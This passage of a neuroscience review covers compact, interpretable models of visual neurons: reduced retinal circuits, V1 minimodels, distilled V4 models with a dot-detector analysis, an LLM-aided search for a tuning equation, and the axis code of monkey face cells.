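In 2023 Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied the same method and found a different circuit, with two OFF pathways and one ON pathway. The ON pathway and one of the OFF pathways drive the burst, and the balance between them again sets its timing. The researchers then built this circuit as a separate model, which filters the flashes in three ways, adds the results and applies a threshold. This model reproduced the main features of the response. A network trained only on white noise had no such ON pathway and did not produce the burst.

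The 2019 and 2023 papers both propose a mix of two pathways with different timing, but they identify different pathways. An experimenter would therefore silence different cells depending on which paper they followed.

### Other responses from the same parts

Tanaka and colleagues reduced the network for three other known responses as well.

| Response | What ganglion cells do | Kinds of unit needed | How the circuit works |
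|---|---|---|---|
| Missing flash | Fire a burst timed to the flash | 3 | An early and a late pathway mix in different proportions |
| Latency coding | Fire sooner after a larger change in contrast | 2 | Delayed inhibition cuts off the late part of the response |
| Motion reversal | Fire together at a fixed delay after a moving bar turns back | 2 | Inhibition cuts off excitation, more so if the bar turned further away |
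| Motion anticipation | Keep the peak of activity from lagging behind a moving bar | 2 | Inhibition trims the trailing edge of the activity |

The last three circuits use the same two kinds of unit, and the circuit for the missing flash needs one more. So three of the eight kinds in the first layer are enough to produce all four responses. Each circuit can be explained in a sentence or two.

The motion circuits have more parts than the table suggests, because each kind of unit appears at 36 positions. Their effective weights also change quickly. After a bar turns back, the activities of one kind of unit would cancel out if the ganglion cell added them with fixed weights. The burst occurs because the effective weights switch sign as signals cross later thresholds. Finding these weights for a new stimulus requires running the full network.

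One of the short explanations, the 2019 circuit for latency coding, also turned out to be too simple. It relies on fast excitation from an OFF pathway and slow inhibition from an ON pathway. Maheswaranathan and colleagues later found that the network has both excitation and inhibition within each pathway, and that either pathway shows the effect. This better fits an older experiment in which a drug blocked the ON pathway and the OFF pathway still fired sooner after larger changes.

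The network learned from natural scenes, but no single reduced circuit explains its responses to them. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that different bursts during natural scenes came from different combinations of the eight kinds of unit, while bursts during white noise mostly came from one combination. Researchers understand the network's response to a missing flash by the standard that Gao and Ganguli borrowed from Feynman, because they can predict how the burst will shift without running the network. They can't yet predict the network's response to an arbitrary film this way.

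The full network also fails to reproduce some of what the retina does. Some ganglion cells distinguish an object moving against its background from movement of the whole image, but the network learned to do this only after the researchers trained it on films of swimming fish. It still can't adapt over several seconds, because its memory lasts 400 milliseconds. *Unraveling neural coding of dynamic natural visual scenes via convolutional recurrent neural networks* (Zheng, Jia and colleagues, 2021) found that recurrent connections were important for predicting responses to changing natural scenes. McIntosh and colleagues had seen no gain in accuracy from adding them, although their recurrent network did learn to adapt to contrast.

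### Testing the circuit

*Temporal pattern recognition in retinal ganglion cells is mediated by dynamical inhibitory synapses* (Ebert, Buffet and colleagues, 2024) reports the most relevant experiment. The researchers recorded from isolated mouse retinas during series of 12 dark flashes. Of 143 ON cells that responded after the flashes ended, 40 shifted the timing of their burst with the interval between flashes. The researchers then added strychnine, which blocks inhibition from amacrine cells that use glycine as their transmitter. The 12 cells they analysed still fired the burst, but the slope of its timing against the flash interval fell from 1.13 to 0.07.

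Ebert and colleagues conclude that the purely excitatory mechanism in the 2019 circuit doesn't fit this result. They suspect that the circuit's pathways blend the properties of bipolar and amacrine cells. This is possible because an effective weight measures a unit's net effect on the ganglion cell, so a positive weight may represent direct excitation or a route through inhibitory cells in the layer that the reduction removed.

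Strychnine made the burst come earlier after slow flashes and hardly changed its timing after the fastest ones. Removing the early pathway from the 2019 circuit, by contrast, should leave a late burst at every flash rate. In the mouse, the drug therefore seems to have removed something that normally delays the burst when flashes are slow.

Ebert and colleagues propose that an OFF amacrine cell sets the timing of the burst. Dark flashes activate the cell, and its inhibition delays the burst. The cell's synapse weakens with use, by about 30 per cent with fast flashes but only about 10 per cent with slow ones, so the burst comes sooner after fast flashes. In their model, the slope falls from 1.13 to about 0.3 if they remove the amacrine cell or keep its synapse at constant strength.

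This model has 19 parameters, and the researchers chose some of them by hand to get a slope of 1, so matching that slope is weak evidence for the model. A better test was its prediction that the timing would be less accurate after only five flashes, because the synapse has not yet settled. In the model the slope fell to 0.63, and in the recordings it fell from 0.84 to 0.69.

Several doubts remain. Strychnine affects the whole retina, and no available method stops the synapse from tiring without also changing its strength. The networks were fitted to salamanders, which may use a different mechanism. Schwartz and Berry found that the salamander's burst survives when amacrine inhibition is blocked, but they did not check whether its timing still shifted. Ebert and colleagues also thought it was hard to judge whether the 2019 model had the right slope. The 2023 paper reports slopes centred near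 1 for the full network.

More recent work has not settled which circuit is right. *The mysterious middlemen making your vision pop*, a 2025 review of amacrine cells, says that glycine-releasing cells are critical for the timing but that nobody has identified which cells they are. Another review, *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025), still describes deep networks as trading interpretability for flexibility. *Temporal prediction captures retinal spiking responses across animal species* (2026) argues that the retina signals features useful for predicting what comes next. That could explain the purpose of such responses, but it doesn't test the three pathways.

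It is also unclear how much the retina's response to a missing flash involves prediction. In both proposed circuits, the burst is a rebound whose timing depends on recent flashes, and no part compares an expected flash with the actual light. Ebert and colleagues found that the apparent prediction fails when each dark flash lasts half the interval between flashes. The series is just as regular and the burst still comes, but its timing no longer follows the interval.

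## Small models of single neurons in visual cortex

Signals from the retina enter the cortex at the primary visual cortex (V1) and travel on to areas such as V4, about halfway along the pathway for recognising objects. Neuroscientists have had a short account of V1 neurons for decades, but it predicts their responses to photographs badly. Large neural networks predict these responses much better, but nobody can follow what their millions of parameters do.

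Researchers have since found much smaller networks that predict single neurons in V1 and V4 nearly as well as the large ones. They can explain in a few sentences how one model of a V4 neuron detects small dots. It is less clear whether many such models together give a short explanation of a whole visual area.

### Oriented filters

In the classical account, each V1 neuron that prefers edges or stripes at one angle has a Gabor filter, which is a wave that fades out with distance from its centre:

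g(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²)/2σ²) cos(2πfx + φ).

Here x runs across the stripes and y runs along them. σ sets the size of the filter, f sets how close together the stripes are, and φ sets whether a light or a dark stripe lies at the centre. Rotating the axes changes the preferred angle. A simple cell is an LN model with this filter, and it fires only if the filter's output is positive.

Complex cells also prefer one angle, but they respond wherever the stripe falls within a small region. The energy model explains this with two Gabor filters that differ only by a quarter-cycle shift in their waves. If their outputs are a and b, the response is √(a² + b²). When a striped pattern slides past, a changes like a cosine and b like a sine, so the response stays the same.

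Du and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two cell types to each of their mouse neurons. They described each neuron by its filter's position, five numbers for the filter's shape, and two weights for the mixture. This model predicted 0.21 of the explainable variance (the part of a neuron's variation that isn't noise), even less than the 0.31 predicted by an LN model whose filter could take any form.

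The classical models work reasonably well for gratings (patterns of parallel stripes). To find better models for photographs, Cadena, Denfield and colleagues recorded from V1 in two monkeys as they viewed images (*Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, 2019). They ran the same images through VGG-19, a network with 16 convolutional layers that had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They predicted each neuron's response from a weighted sum of the units in one layer.

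The fifth layer worked best, explaining 51.6 per cent of the explainable variance in 166 neurons, compared with 31 per cent for the first layer. A network trained directly on the recordings did about as well as the fifth layer. The best models needed at least four nonlinear steps, and Cadena and colleagues concluded that neuroscientists had to revise their view of V1 as a bank of Gabor filters.

### Two layers are enough for V1

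Du and colleagues asked how much of such a network is needed to model V1. They recorded mouse responses to up to 65,000 image presentations and removed parts of their network as long as it still predicted well. The network predicted 0.61 of the explainable variance with one convolutional layer and 0.71 with two. Further layers raised this only to 0.73.

They also used the monkey recordings that Cadena and colleagues had made public. A two-layer network and a four-layer network both scored 0.56, while the best model from the earlier study scored 0.50 by their calculation. The four nonlinear steps therefore seem to have been more a feature of the earlier models than of the neurons.

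Du and colleagues traced most of their model's advantage in mice to its last step, the readout, which turns the final layer's activity into a prediction for one neuron. For each neuron, their readout adds up activity over a region of the image, while the readout in an earlier standard model uses a single position. The earlier model scored only 0.37 with one layer and needed three or four to approach its best score of 0.68. Without this pooling, a network probably needs extra layers to combine information from neighbouring positions.

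*Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* also found that shallow models did well. Its networks were trained on visual tasks, and those with only four convolutional layers predicted the activity of mouse neurons at least as well as much deeper ones did.

Sixteen filters were enough in the first layer, and most of them looked like Gabor filters or like a spot with a surround of the opposite sign. The second layer needed about 320 filters when one network predicted all the neurons together.

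Du and colleagues suspected that each neuron used only a few of the wide network's 320 second-layer filters. They tested this with "minimodels", each fitted to a single neuron. A minimodel keeps the 16 first-layer filters fixed and learns its own second layer of up to 64 filters, while a penalty during training pushes unneeded readout weights to zero. The minimodels kept an average of 32 second-layer filters for mouse neurons and only 7 for monkey neurons. They still predicted as well as the wide network, scoring 0.71 for mouse neurons and 0.56 for monkey neurons. First-layer filters learned from one mouse worked as well for another mouse's neurons.

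A minimodel of a monkey neuron thus has few parts. It applies 16 simple filters to the image, combines their outputs into about seven features that are more complex, adds up each feature over a small region, and takes a weighted sum in which some features excite the neuron and others inhibit it. Someone can see what drives the neuron by looking at the images that most activate each feature. The model leaves 44 per cent of the explainable variance in monkeys unexplained, as does the four-layer network.

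### Where texture invariance arises

Du and colleagues used the minimodels to study invariance. A neuron is invariant to a change if the change doesn't affect its response. For example, a neuron might respond the same way to many patches of tree bark but differently to gravel. In the traditional view, invariance builds up gradually from one stage of the visual system to the next.

To measure it, they cut 350 patches from each of 16 large photographs of textures and showed them to four of the mice. They evened out simple differences between the textures, such as contrast and the average amount of fine detail. A decoder still identified the texture correctly from a single presentation in 53.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 6 per cent for guessing. For each neuron, they calculated how much of its variation came from the difference between two textures rather than from differences between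 patches of the same texture. The minimodels matched the real neurons well on this measure.

Invariance in the minimodels rose mainly at the readout, where a neuron combines its inputs, rather than building up gradually. Neurons were more invariant when they pooled over a larger area and when their input features differed more from one another. This makes sense, because if a neuron adds up several different features over a wide area, almost any patch of the same texture will contain some of them.

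The models therefore predict that the inputs to a V1 neuron have very little texture invariance and that the neuron creates this invariance by combining them. Du and colleagues suggest testing this with sensors that light up when a cell receives the transmitter glutamate, since these could show many of a neuron's inputs at once. Nobody could have found this prediction by inspecting a network with hundreds of second-layer filters.

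### Compressing a model of V4

Neurons in V4 respond to edges, curves, textures and colours, and LN models fail to predict their responses. In *Interpretable modeling of neurons in cortical area V4*, Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2020) pointed out that the networks that did predict them had hundreds of filters, and tried compressing these networks. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) took compression much further. They first built a large model that predicted V4 responses unusually well, then shrank it.

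The researchers collected the data in a closed loop, alternating between recording from monkeys and training the model. The model's current state helped determine which images the monkeys saw next, a method called active learning. The study's 2023 preprint, *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, describes 44 recording sessions with three monkeys. Each session covered about 50 neurons and 2,000 images, and the researchers set aside four sessions for testing.

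The large model has 60 million parameters and works in two stages. An image first passes through part of ResNet50, a network trained to recognise objects. The activity in one of its middle layers then goes into a group of smaller convolutional networks, which the researchers trained on the V4 recordings. These networks start from different random weights, so they make different errors when trained on limited data. Averaging their predictions cancels many of these errors.

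Cowley and colleagues started shrinking the large model by distillation. They ran 12 million photographs through it and recorded its predictions. Then, for each neuron, they trained a network with five layers of 100 filters to reproduce those predictions.

The researchers then pruned the small network by removing the filters that contributed least to its output, retraining what was left, and repeating this until its predictions were 5 per cent worse than the large model's. This produced a separate compact model for each neuron, with about 12,000 parameters, 5,000 times fewer than the large model. A typical one has 164 filters, few enough to draw all of them in one diagram.

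The preprint gives these median noise-corrected scores:

| Model | R² | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Large model | 0.60 | 60 million parameters |
| Compact models | 0.55 | About 12,000 parameters per neuron |
| ResNet50 features with a linear readout | 0.45 | About 6 million parameters |
| Small network trained directly on the recordings | 0.11 | Five layers of 100 filters |

The published version gives the same parameter count and 5,000-fold reduction as the preprint, and describes the accuracy as comparable. The preprint reports that the large model improves on networks trained for object recognition by about 50 per cent, while Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *AI, monkey brains, and the virtue of small thinking*, a news release about the published study, reports an improvement of more than 30 per cent over competing models. The scores in the table give a gain of one third over ResNet50.

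ResNet50 is a reasonable network to compare with. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* tested 23 networks trained on different visual tasks and found that those trained to classify what an image shows predicted V4 best.

Compression accounts for little of what the compact models miss. They leave 45 per cent of the explainable variance unpredicted, but the large model, with 60 million parameters, leaves 40 per cent. The compact models also do well and badly on the same neurons as the large model, with a correlation of 0.96 between the scores, so the loss from compression isn't concentrated in a particular kind of neuron.

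The V4 result shows that a researcher can need millions of parameters to find a function that takes only thousands to write down. This is consistent with Lillicrap and Kording's point that image classifiers are hard to shrink, because predicting one neuron's responses is a much narrower task than naming the object in a photograph.

### Why the large model was necessary

A network of the same kind as the compact models, but trained without the large model's help, learned almost nothing useful about the neurons, scoring 0.11 (last row of the table). It is therefore unclear whether the compact models are a simple alternative to the large one.

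Cowley and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Each session supplied only about 2,000 images, and the recorded responses were noisy, so the small network fitted quirks of the data that didn't carry over to new images. The large model could predict a noise-free response to any photograph, which gave the small network 12 million examples to learn from. The information in those predictions came from the other recording sessions and from ResNet50's training on object recognition.

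The large model was therefore part of the method for finding the compact models, but it isn't part of the explanation. Anyone who has a compact model can run it, inspect it and test it on new recordings without the large model. Because the compact models were found using the large one, they can inherit its mistakes, and researchers can't simply repeat the procedure in an area without a good large model.

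The V1 minimodels also suggest that the need to train a small V4 model from a large one comes more from scarce data than from the neurons. Du and colleagues fitted the minimodels directly to the recordings, apart from the 16 shared filters, using about 30,000 training images per mouse. The minimodels' scores improved with more images, but hardly at all when more neurons were fitted together. With that many images for each V4 neuron, a small network might be fitted directly too.

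### Images designed to drive a neuron

Cowley and colleagues next tested whether the compact models could predict responses to unusual images. In the preprint's experiments, they trained the models on data from earlier sessions, used each model to choose or create images, and showed those images to the monkeys in later sessions.

The researchers first searched 500,000 photographs for the ones that each model predicted would activate its neuron most strongly. The real neurons responded about 2.4 times as strongly to these as to randomly chosen photographs. The researchers then generated images by changing random noise step by step to raise each model's output. These images, which showed edges, curves, dots or textures, produced about 2.5 times the usual response.

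The models had predicted that the synthesised images would drive the neurons more strongly than the best photographs, but the two kinds of image worked about equally well. The compact models thus overestimated the neurons' responses to images unlike any photograph.

A harder test used adversarial images, which differ slightly from an ordinary photograph but change a model's output a lot. Pixel intensities, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by at most 0.04 on average, so each altered image still looked much like the original. Images altered to raise the model's output increased the real neurons' responses by 84 per cent on average, and images altered to lower it reduced them by 33 per cent. Most changes this small would presumably have little effect on the neurons, so these results are good evidence that the models capture what the neurons respond to.

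But an image that excites a neuron describes only part of its tuning. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) used networks fitted to V1 and V4 neurons in monkeys to predict responses to 1.2 million images. They focused on neurons that respond to many images in a graded way. Many of these neurons fired above their resting level for one feature and below it for another. Between these extremes, the response changed roughly in proportion to an image's similarity to each feature.

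This lets us describe such a neuron briefly, with two features and a scale between them. The description doesn't fit every neuron, since others respond strongly to a few images and stay nearly silent for the rest. Karantzas and colleagues also left out about half of the V4 neurons they recorded because their networks predicted those neurons' responses too poorly.

### How the dot detector works

To explain how a neuron comes to prefer certain images, rather than only predict which ones it prefers, Cowley and colleagues examined the inner workings of one compact model whose preferred images were full of dots. The model responded most to three or four small dots towards the right of the image, and their exact positions within that region made little difference. The team confirmed in further recordings that some real V4 neurons resemble dot detectors.

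Cowley and colleagues found none of the dot-shaped filters, each with a positive centre and a negative ring, that one might expect in such a model. To locate the source of the preference, they removed filters one at a time and checked whether the model still distinguished small dots from large ones. Removing a single filter from the first three layers almost always made little difference, but removing one particular filter from the fourth layer made the model respond equally to dots of all sizes.

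So the preference for small dots appears when the fourth layer combines several filters from the third. To find out which ones, the researchers removed third-layer filters one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal mattered least. After they had removed 40 of the 54, the model still preferred small dots. Only about ten filters contributed much, and they examined the six most important.

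Four of the six respond to the curved corners of a dot, one each for the top left, top right, bottom left and bottom right. The other two respond negatively to long edges. The model adds the six outputs at each position, sets negative sums to zero, and then adds up the results over the whole image.

The four corners of a small dot are so close together that the outputs of the four curve filters overlap, and their sum is large where they do. The dot has no long edges, so there is little inhibition, and the model responds. A large dot still activates all four curve filters, but at separate positions, so their outputs don't add up. Its sides also look like long edges, which makes the inhibition strong. A tiny dot produces too little activity for the model to respond.

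An example with invented numbers shows why the overlap is important. Suppose each curve filter gives 1 when it clearly detects its curve, and the model subtracts 2 from the sum at every position before setting negative values to zero.

| Dot | Curve filters at the best position | Edge filters | After subtracting 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.6 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
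| Small | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Large | 1 | −3 | −4 | 0 |

Without the subtraction and the inhibition, the large dot would give as much total output as the small one, because four separate responses of 1 have the same sum as four responses at one position. The exact position of a dot matters little because the model's last step adds up the output over the whole image, and a dot contributes the same amount wherever it produces an overlap.

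This explanation is short and involves few parts, but it covers only the preference for small dots. Most of the other third-layer filters do something else, perhaps filtering out background textures or making the model sensitive to the number of dots. The explanation also assumes that the first two layers detect curves and edges. It concerns only one model, which was chosen because its preference was easy to recognise. A neuron that prefers a texture we have no name for could be much harder to explain.

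This explanation also describes a model, and Cowley and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis about the brain. Removing filters shows how the model works, but a real V4 neuron could have the same preference for another reason. There is reason for caution because blocking inhibition in the mouse retina produced a result that didn't fit the circuit researchers had extracted from a network. A similar experiment could test the dot detector. If the hypothesis is right, cells tuned to long edges should inhibit dot neurons, and blocking this inhibition should make the dot neurons respond more to large dots.

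Nobody knows why the brain has dot detectors either. Cowley suggests they help find eyes, and the preprint also mentions groups of distant objects, such as a flock of geese.

### From one neuron to an area

A description of V4 that used a separate model for each neuron could be very long even if each model were short.

One alternative is a single large model shared across animals. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* trains one core network for mouse visual cortex and adapts it to individual mice. The paper uses the model to run experiments that would take too long on an animal, and compares its tuning with that of about 30,000 real neurons in four visual areas. Such a model is convenient for predicting responses, but it is not a short explanation of them.

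The compact V4 models are more promising because they have a lot in common. Almost all of them have many filters in their first three layers and far fewer in the last two. Cowley and colleagues call the narrowing between the third and fourth layers the consolidation step. When they compared the models, only the early layers were similar. The models' outputs had little in common, with an average squared correlation of only 0.11 between the predicted responses of pairs of neurons.

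This suggested that many neurons could share the early filters, so Cowley and colleagues built a network in which all the test neurons used the same first three layers and each kept its own later stages. With only 10 filters in each shared layer, it predicted the neurons' responses better than ResNet50 did. Its accuracy began to level off at about 50 filters per layer, and the images it predicted each neuron would prefer looked much like those from networks with 100 or 200 filters per layer. The particular filters matter, since random ones in the shared layers worked less well.

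The four test sessions contained roughly 200 neurons. Separate models with 164 filters each would need about 33,000 filters in total, most of them in the early layers. When the models share early filters, 150 of these serve all the neurons. The reduction should grow with the number of neurons, if the same filters also suit neurons in other parts of V4. In the published study, Cowley and colleagues found that models of V1 and of the inferior temporal cortex also compress strongly, so the approach isn't limited to one area.

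Sharing filters shortens the first half of each model but not the consolidation step, which differs from neuron to neuron. The researchers also didn't prune the network with shared filters, so we can't infer from its result how short a complete description of the 200 neurons could be. In V1, likewise, all the neurons share 16 first-layer filters, but Du and colleagues found no apparent clusters among the second-layer features of different neurons. If those features had fallen into, say, twenty types, a researcher could have listed the types and assigned each neuron to one. Instead, an account of either area seems to consist of a short part that all the neurons share and a long table of what each neuron does with it.

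### Many dimensions

Recordings of whole populations also suggest that no short list of features is enough. Researchers can treat each neuron's firing as one coordinate, so that the response of 10,000 neurons to an image is a point in a space with 10,000 dimensions. If most neurons did nearly the same thing, the points for different images would lie close to a surface with only a few dimensions. Researchers could then describe the population by a few patterns of activity and how strongly each image evokes them.

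In 2019, Stringer and colleagues found that a few patterns of activity in mouse V1 captured most of the response to images, but each additional pattern still helped a little, as Quanta Magazine's *A Power Law Keeps the Brain's Perceptions Balanced* (2019) describes. The contributions shrank according to a power law, with the nth pattern contributing in proportion to 1/nᵃ for some fixed a. The activity doesn't reduce to a few patterns, because a power law has no natural cut-off after which the rest can be ignored.

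Du and colleagues explain how V1 can have many dimensions even if the first layer is small. They describe V1 as "a high-dimensional expansion of a low-dimensional filterbank". A few filters can be combined in many ways, just as a few letters can spell many words. The many dimensions come from the variety of combinations, so the objection applies to the table of combinations but not to the filters.

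Recent work on gratings, a simpler kind of stimulus, shows that even a single equation can produce many dimensions. Mouse V1's responses to gratings also follow a power law, even when the gratings differ only in angle. The usual equations for angle tuning can't explain this. They describe a neuron's response as a smooth bump, the Gaussian exp(−θ²), where θ is the scaled difference between the grating's angle and the neuron's preferred angle. A population of such neurons would have only a few dimensions that matter.

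### A language model finds a tuning equation

In *Characterizing neuronal population geometry with AI equation discovery*, a group at University College London used a large language model to search for a better equation. Each candidate was a short program that predicted a neuron's response from the stimulus and a few parameters. A separate program, which stayed the same throughout, scored how well each candidate fitted the recordings.

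The researchers describe their search in The Transmitter's *How to collaborate with AI*. At each step they gave the language model the code and scores of earlier candidates, along with plots of where these differed from the data, and asked for a better one. They included good candidates in later prompts. The system tried a few hundred equations in 45 minutes for $8.25.

The main change in the winning equation was to replace the Gaussian's exponent of 2 with an adjustable number p:

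r(θ) = exp(−|θ|ᵖ).

For p = 2, this is the old Gaussian bump. *AI-Discovered Tuning Equations Explain High-Dimensional Population Codes*, a conference abstract by the group, reports that the V1 neurons clustered near p = 1, which gives the curve a sharp peak. Both curves fall to about 0.37 of their maximum at θ = 1, and they differ most noticeably near the peak. At θ = 0.1, the Gaussian has fallen by 1 per cent and the pointed curve by almost 10 per cent.

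The sharp point of the tuning curve produces the many dimensions. Suppose a population contains a copy of the same curve centred on every angle. Its independent patterns of activity are then waves around the circle of preferred angles, and each wave's share of the variance is proportional to the square of its amplitude in the tuning curve. A curve with a sharp point contains fast waves in addition to the slow ones that make up a smooth bump.

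For exp(−|θ|), the amplitude of a wave of frequency k is proportional to 1/(1 + k²), so at high frequencies the variance falls as 1/k⁴, or about sixteenfold with each doubling of k. For the Gaussian, the variance is proportional to exp(−k²/2), so it falls about 400-fold from k = 2 to 4 and more than 20-billion-fold from 4 to 8.

In the recordings, the variance fell as the fourth power, as the pointed curve predicts. Harris (2025), a member of the group, gives the exponent for other values of p below 2 as 2(p + 1). The search had used only the fits to single neurons, so the agreement with the population is an independent test of the equation. For single neurons, the new equation was only modestly better than the old one, because the two differ little away from the peak. A small error in a model of one neuron can therefore become a large error in predictions about the population.

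This weakens the argument from dimensionality. A high-dimensional population code can have a short explanation, since here one additional parameter per neuron accounts for it. The same equation fitted head-direction cells in the thalamus better than the classical equations did.

However, the equation has succeeded only with stimuli that vary along one dimension, and photographs vary in far more ways. It also describes how neurons respond without explaining the mechanism. The group has shown that a model circuit can turn smooth inputs into pointed outputs, but the circuit in V1 may work differently.

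People did much of the work. They chose the question, the data and the scoring method, recognised why the result mattered, and proved the connection between pointed peaks and many dimensions. The equation is common in other sciences, and in retrospect they found it obvious and wondered why they hadn't thought of it. Lillicrap and Kording's argument about Go relies partly on people's failure to find a short set of rules, but here people had overlooked a short equation that a fairly simple search could find.

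Such searches don't always find a short program that predicts as well as a large network. Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2025) used a similar method to find short programs that predict behaviour, but an ordinary neural network with no limit on its form predicted it significantly better. Their search may have missed a short program that does as well, or there may not be one.

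## How face cells in monkeys encode faces

Signals about objects travel from V4 to the inferotemporal cortex. In macaques, this area contains small regions called face patches, which have many face cells. These neurons fire more for faces than for other objects. Some researchers doubted that anyone could write down a simple model of face cells, because so many stages of processing separate them from the retina.

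*The code for facial identity in the primate brain* (Chang and Tsao, 2017) describes a face by 50 numbers and predicts a face cell's firing rate from a weighted sum of them. This rule can be written in one line and predicts the responses well. But it takes the 50 numbers as its input, rather than the image. Researchers have also since found that the weights change about a tenth of a second after a face appears.

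### Fifty numbers for a face

Chang and Tsao marked 58 landmarks by hand on each of 200 photographs of faces seen from the front, tracing the outline of the face and its features. The positions of the landmarks give the face's shape. The researchers then warped every photograph to move its landmarks to their average positions. The differences that remain between the warped photographs, such as hair colour, are differences in appearance.

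They next used principal component analysis, a method that finds the dimensions along which data vary most, and kept the top 25 dimensions for shape and the top 25 for appearance. Most of these dimensions change several parts of a face at once. The first shape dimension, for example, changes the hairline, face width and eye height together.

The procedure also works in reverse. Given any 50 numbers, a program can generate a realistic new face by changing the average face's appearance and moving its landmarks. The new face looks realistic because shape and appearance are handled separately. If two faces have eyes at different heights, averaging their landmarks gives a face with two eyes at a height in between, instead of the four faint eyes that come from averaging their pixels.

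### One weighted sum per cell

Chang and Tsao generated 2,000 faces in this way and showed them to two monkeys while recording from 205 face cells. About half the cells were in the middle face patches and the rest were in AM, a patch further forward that seems to be the last stage of face processing in this cortex. Their rule for a cell's response is

r = c₀ + c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c₅₀f₅₀.

Here f₁ to f₅₀ are the face's 50 numbers, c₁ to c₅₀ are the cell's weights and c₀ is a constant. The weights define a direction in the space of faces, called the cell's preferred axis, and the response depends only on how far along this axis a face lies. On average, a cell was significantly tuned to only about six of the 50 dimensions. Cells in the middle patches responded mostly to shape, and cells in AM mostly to appearance.

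Because the responses are weighted sums, researchers can also reconstruct a face from the responses to it. Chang and Tsao fitted this reverse step on 1,999 faces and used it to reconstruct the remaining one. The reconstructions look very similar to the faces the monkeys saw, partly because the face generator turns almost any 50 numbers into a realistic face. A better test is whether the reconstruction identifies the right person from 40 candidates. It did so about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing.

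The researchers fitted the rule to 32 cells' responses to 1,900 faces, then tested how well it predicted their responses to 100 other faces. They passed the weighted sum through a fitted curve, which makes the rule an LN model whose inputs are face dimensions instead of pixels. This model explained 57 per cent of the variance, which gives a noise-corrected score of 0.80.

### An axis or a stored face

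According to an older idea, each face cell stores an example of a face and responds more weakly to faces that differ more from it. Some cells in AM seemed to fit this exemplar code because they respond to only a few individuals, whichever way the head is turned.

*A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe* (Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone, 2009) had already reported that cells in the middle patch often respond in a ramp, firing more and more as a facial feature changes in one direction. But a cell that compares each face with a stored one could also respond in a ramp. Suppose faces differ only in width, w, and hair darkness, h, both measured from the average face. An axis cell fires 20 + 4w + 3h spikes per second. An exemplar cell has stored the face with w = 1.6 and h = 1.2, and fires 30 spikes per second minus 5 for each unit of distance from that face.

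| Face | Width | Hair darkness | Axis cell | Exemplar cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite of the stored face | −1.6 | −1.2 | 10 | 10 |
| Average face | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Stored face | 1.6 | 1.2 | 30 | 30 |
| Narrower, with darker hair | 0.4 | 2.8 | 30 | 20 |
| Wider, with lighter hair | 2.8 | −0.4 | 30 | 20 |

The first three faces lie along the axis, and both cells respond to them with the same ramp. The last two lie 2 units from the stored face, at right angles to the axis. In the narrower face, the narrower width lowers the axis cell's rate by 4.8 and the darker hair raises it by 4.8, so the rate stays the same. The exemplar cell responds less to both faces because they are further from its stored face.

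Real AM cells behaved like the axis cell. Their responses hardly changed when faces varied at right angles to their preferred axes, whereas the responses of simulated exemplar cells with the same amount of noise showed a clear peak. In a stricter test, Chang and Tsao worked out a cell's axis while still recording from it, generated 144 faces that varied along the axis and at right angles to it, and showed them to the monkey. Across 22 cells, responses varied on average 8.5 per cent as much at right angles to the axis as along it. The axis model also predicted responses to new faces better than an exemplar model, explaining 57 per cent of the variance compared with 42 per cent.

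These results also explain why some cells respond to only a few individuals. Such a cell's firing rises steeply near one end of its axis, so few faces activate it. Those faces can look quite different from one another, because they may differ in every direction at right angles to the axis.

An axis code can also work with fewer cells, much as a screen mixes its colours from red, green and blue instead of using a separate light for every shade. Chang and Tsao trained a simple network to recognise 200 faces from ten inputs, and axis inputs worked better than exemplar inputs when the faces varied in more than three dimensions.

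In a commentary on the paper, Rossion and Taubert (2017) objected to the claim that it had "cracked the code" for recognising individuals. They pointed out that researchers had long known that face cells respond differently to different faces, and had already proposed that populations of cells identify a person. They called the alternative, that a single neuron encodes a single face, a straw man. Their objection matters for how original the result is, but the flat responses at right angles were still a new measurement, which earlier reports of ramps had not established.

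Later stages of processing do seem to contain cells that respond to one person. Cao (2025) describes neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus that respond to many pictures of the same individual. A later stage could easily build such cells from axis cells, for instance by computing weighted sums of their responses and suppressing all but the largest. In human brain scans, *Adjudicating between face-coding models with individual-face fMRI responses* (2017) found that ramp models fitted better than exemplar models, though a model made of simple Gabor filters did about as well as the ramp models.

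### From pixels to face dimensions

The monkeys saw only images, but Chang and Tsao knew the 50 numbers describing each face because they had generated the faces from them. For the original photographs, they had marked the landmarks themselves. They concluded that "black box" explanations are unnecessary for this part of the cortex. However, they thought the brain most likely computes the face dimensions with something like a deep network, but left open how. Their short explanation therefore covers only the last step, from face dimensions to a cell's response, whereas the compact V4 models cover every step from pixels to a response.

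A weighted sum of the 50 main dimensions of the raw images, without the landmarks aligned, explained only about 30 per cent of the variance. Much of the difficulty of recognising a face therefore lies in finding the right dimensions. The same is true of faces seen from the side. In 46 AM cells, one set of 51 numbers per cell worked for both front views and profiles, but only after the researchers built a second face space for profiles and matched its dimensions to those of the first.

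The faces may also have favoured the model, since they varied only in its own 50 dimensions. Chang, Egger and colleagues therefore used photographs of real faces to compare many models of AM cells in *Explaining face representation in the primate brain using different computational models* (2021). The 50-dimensional model beat all the others except CORnet-Z, a network trained to classify objects other than faces. It tied with CORnet-Z on some sets of faces and did better on others.

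CORnet-Z works from pixels, so it shows that a trained network can supply suitable dimensions without anyone marking landmarks, but the explanation then has to include the network's weights. Networks trained specifically to identify faces did surprisingly badly. A major reason is that training had made them insensitive to things like illumination, which affect the neurons' responses but not a face's identity.

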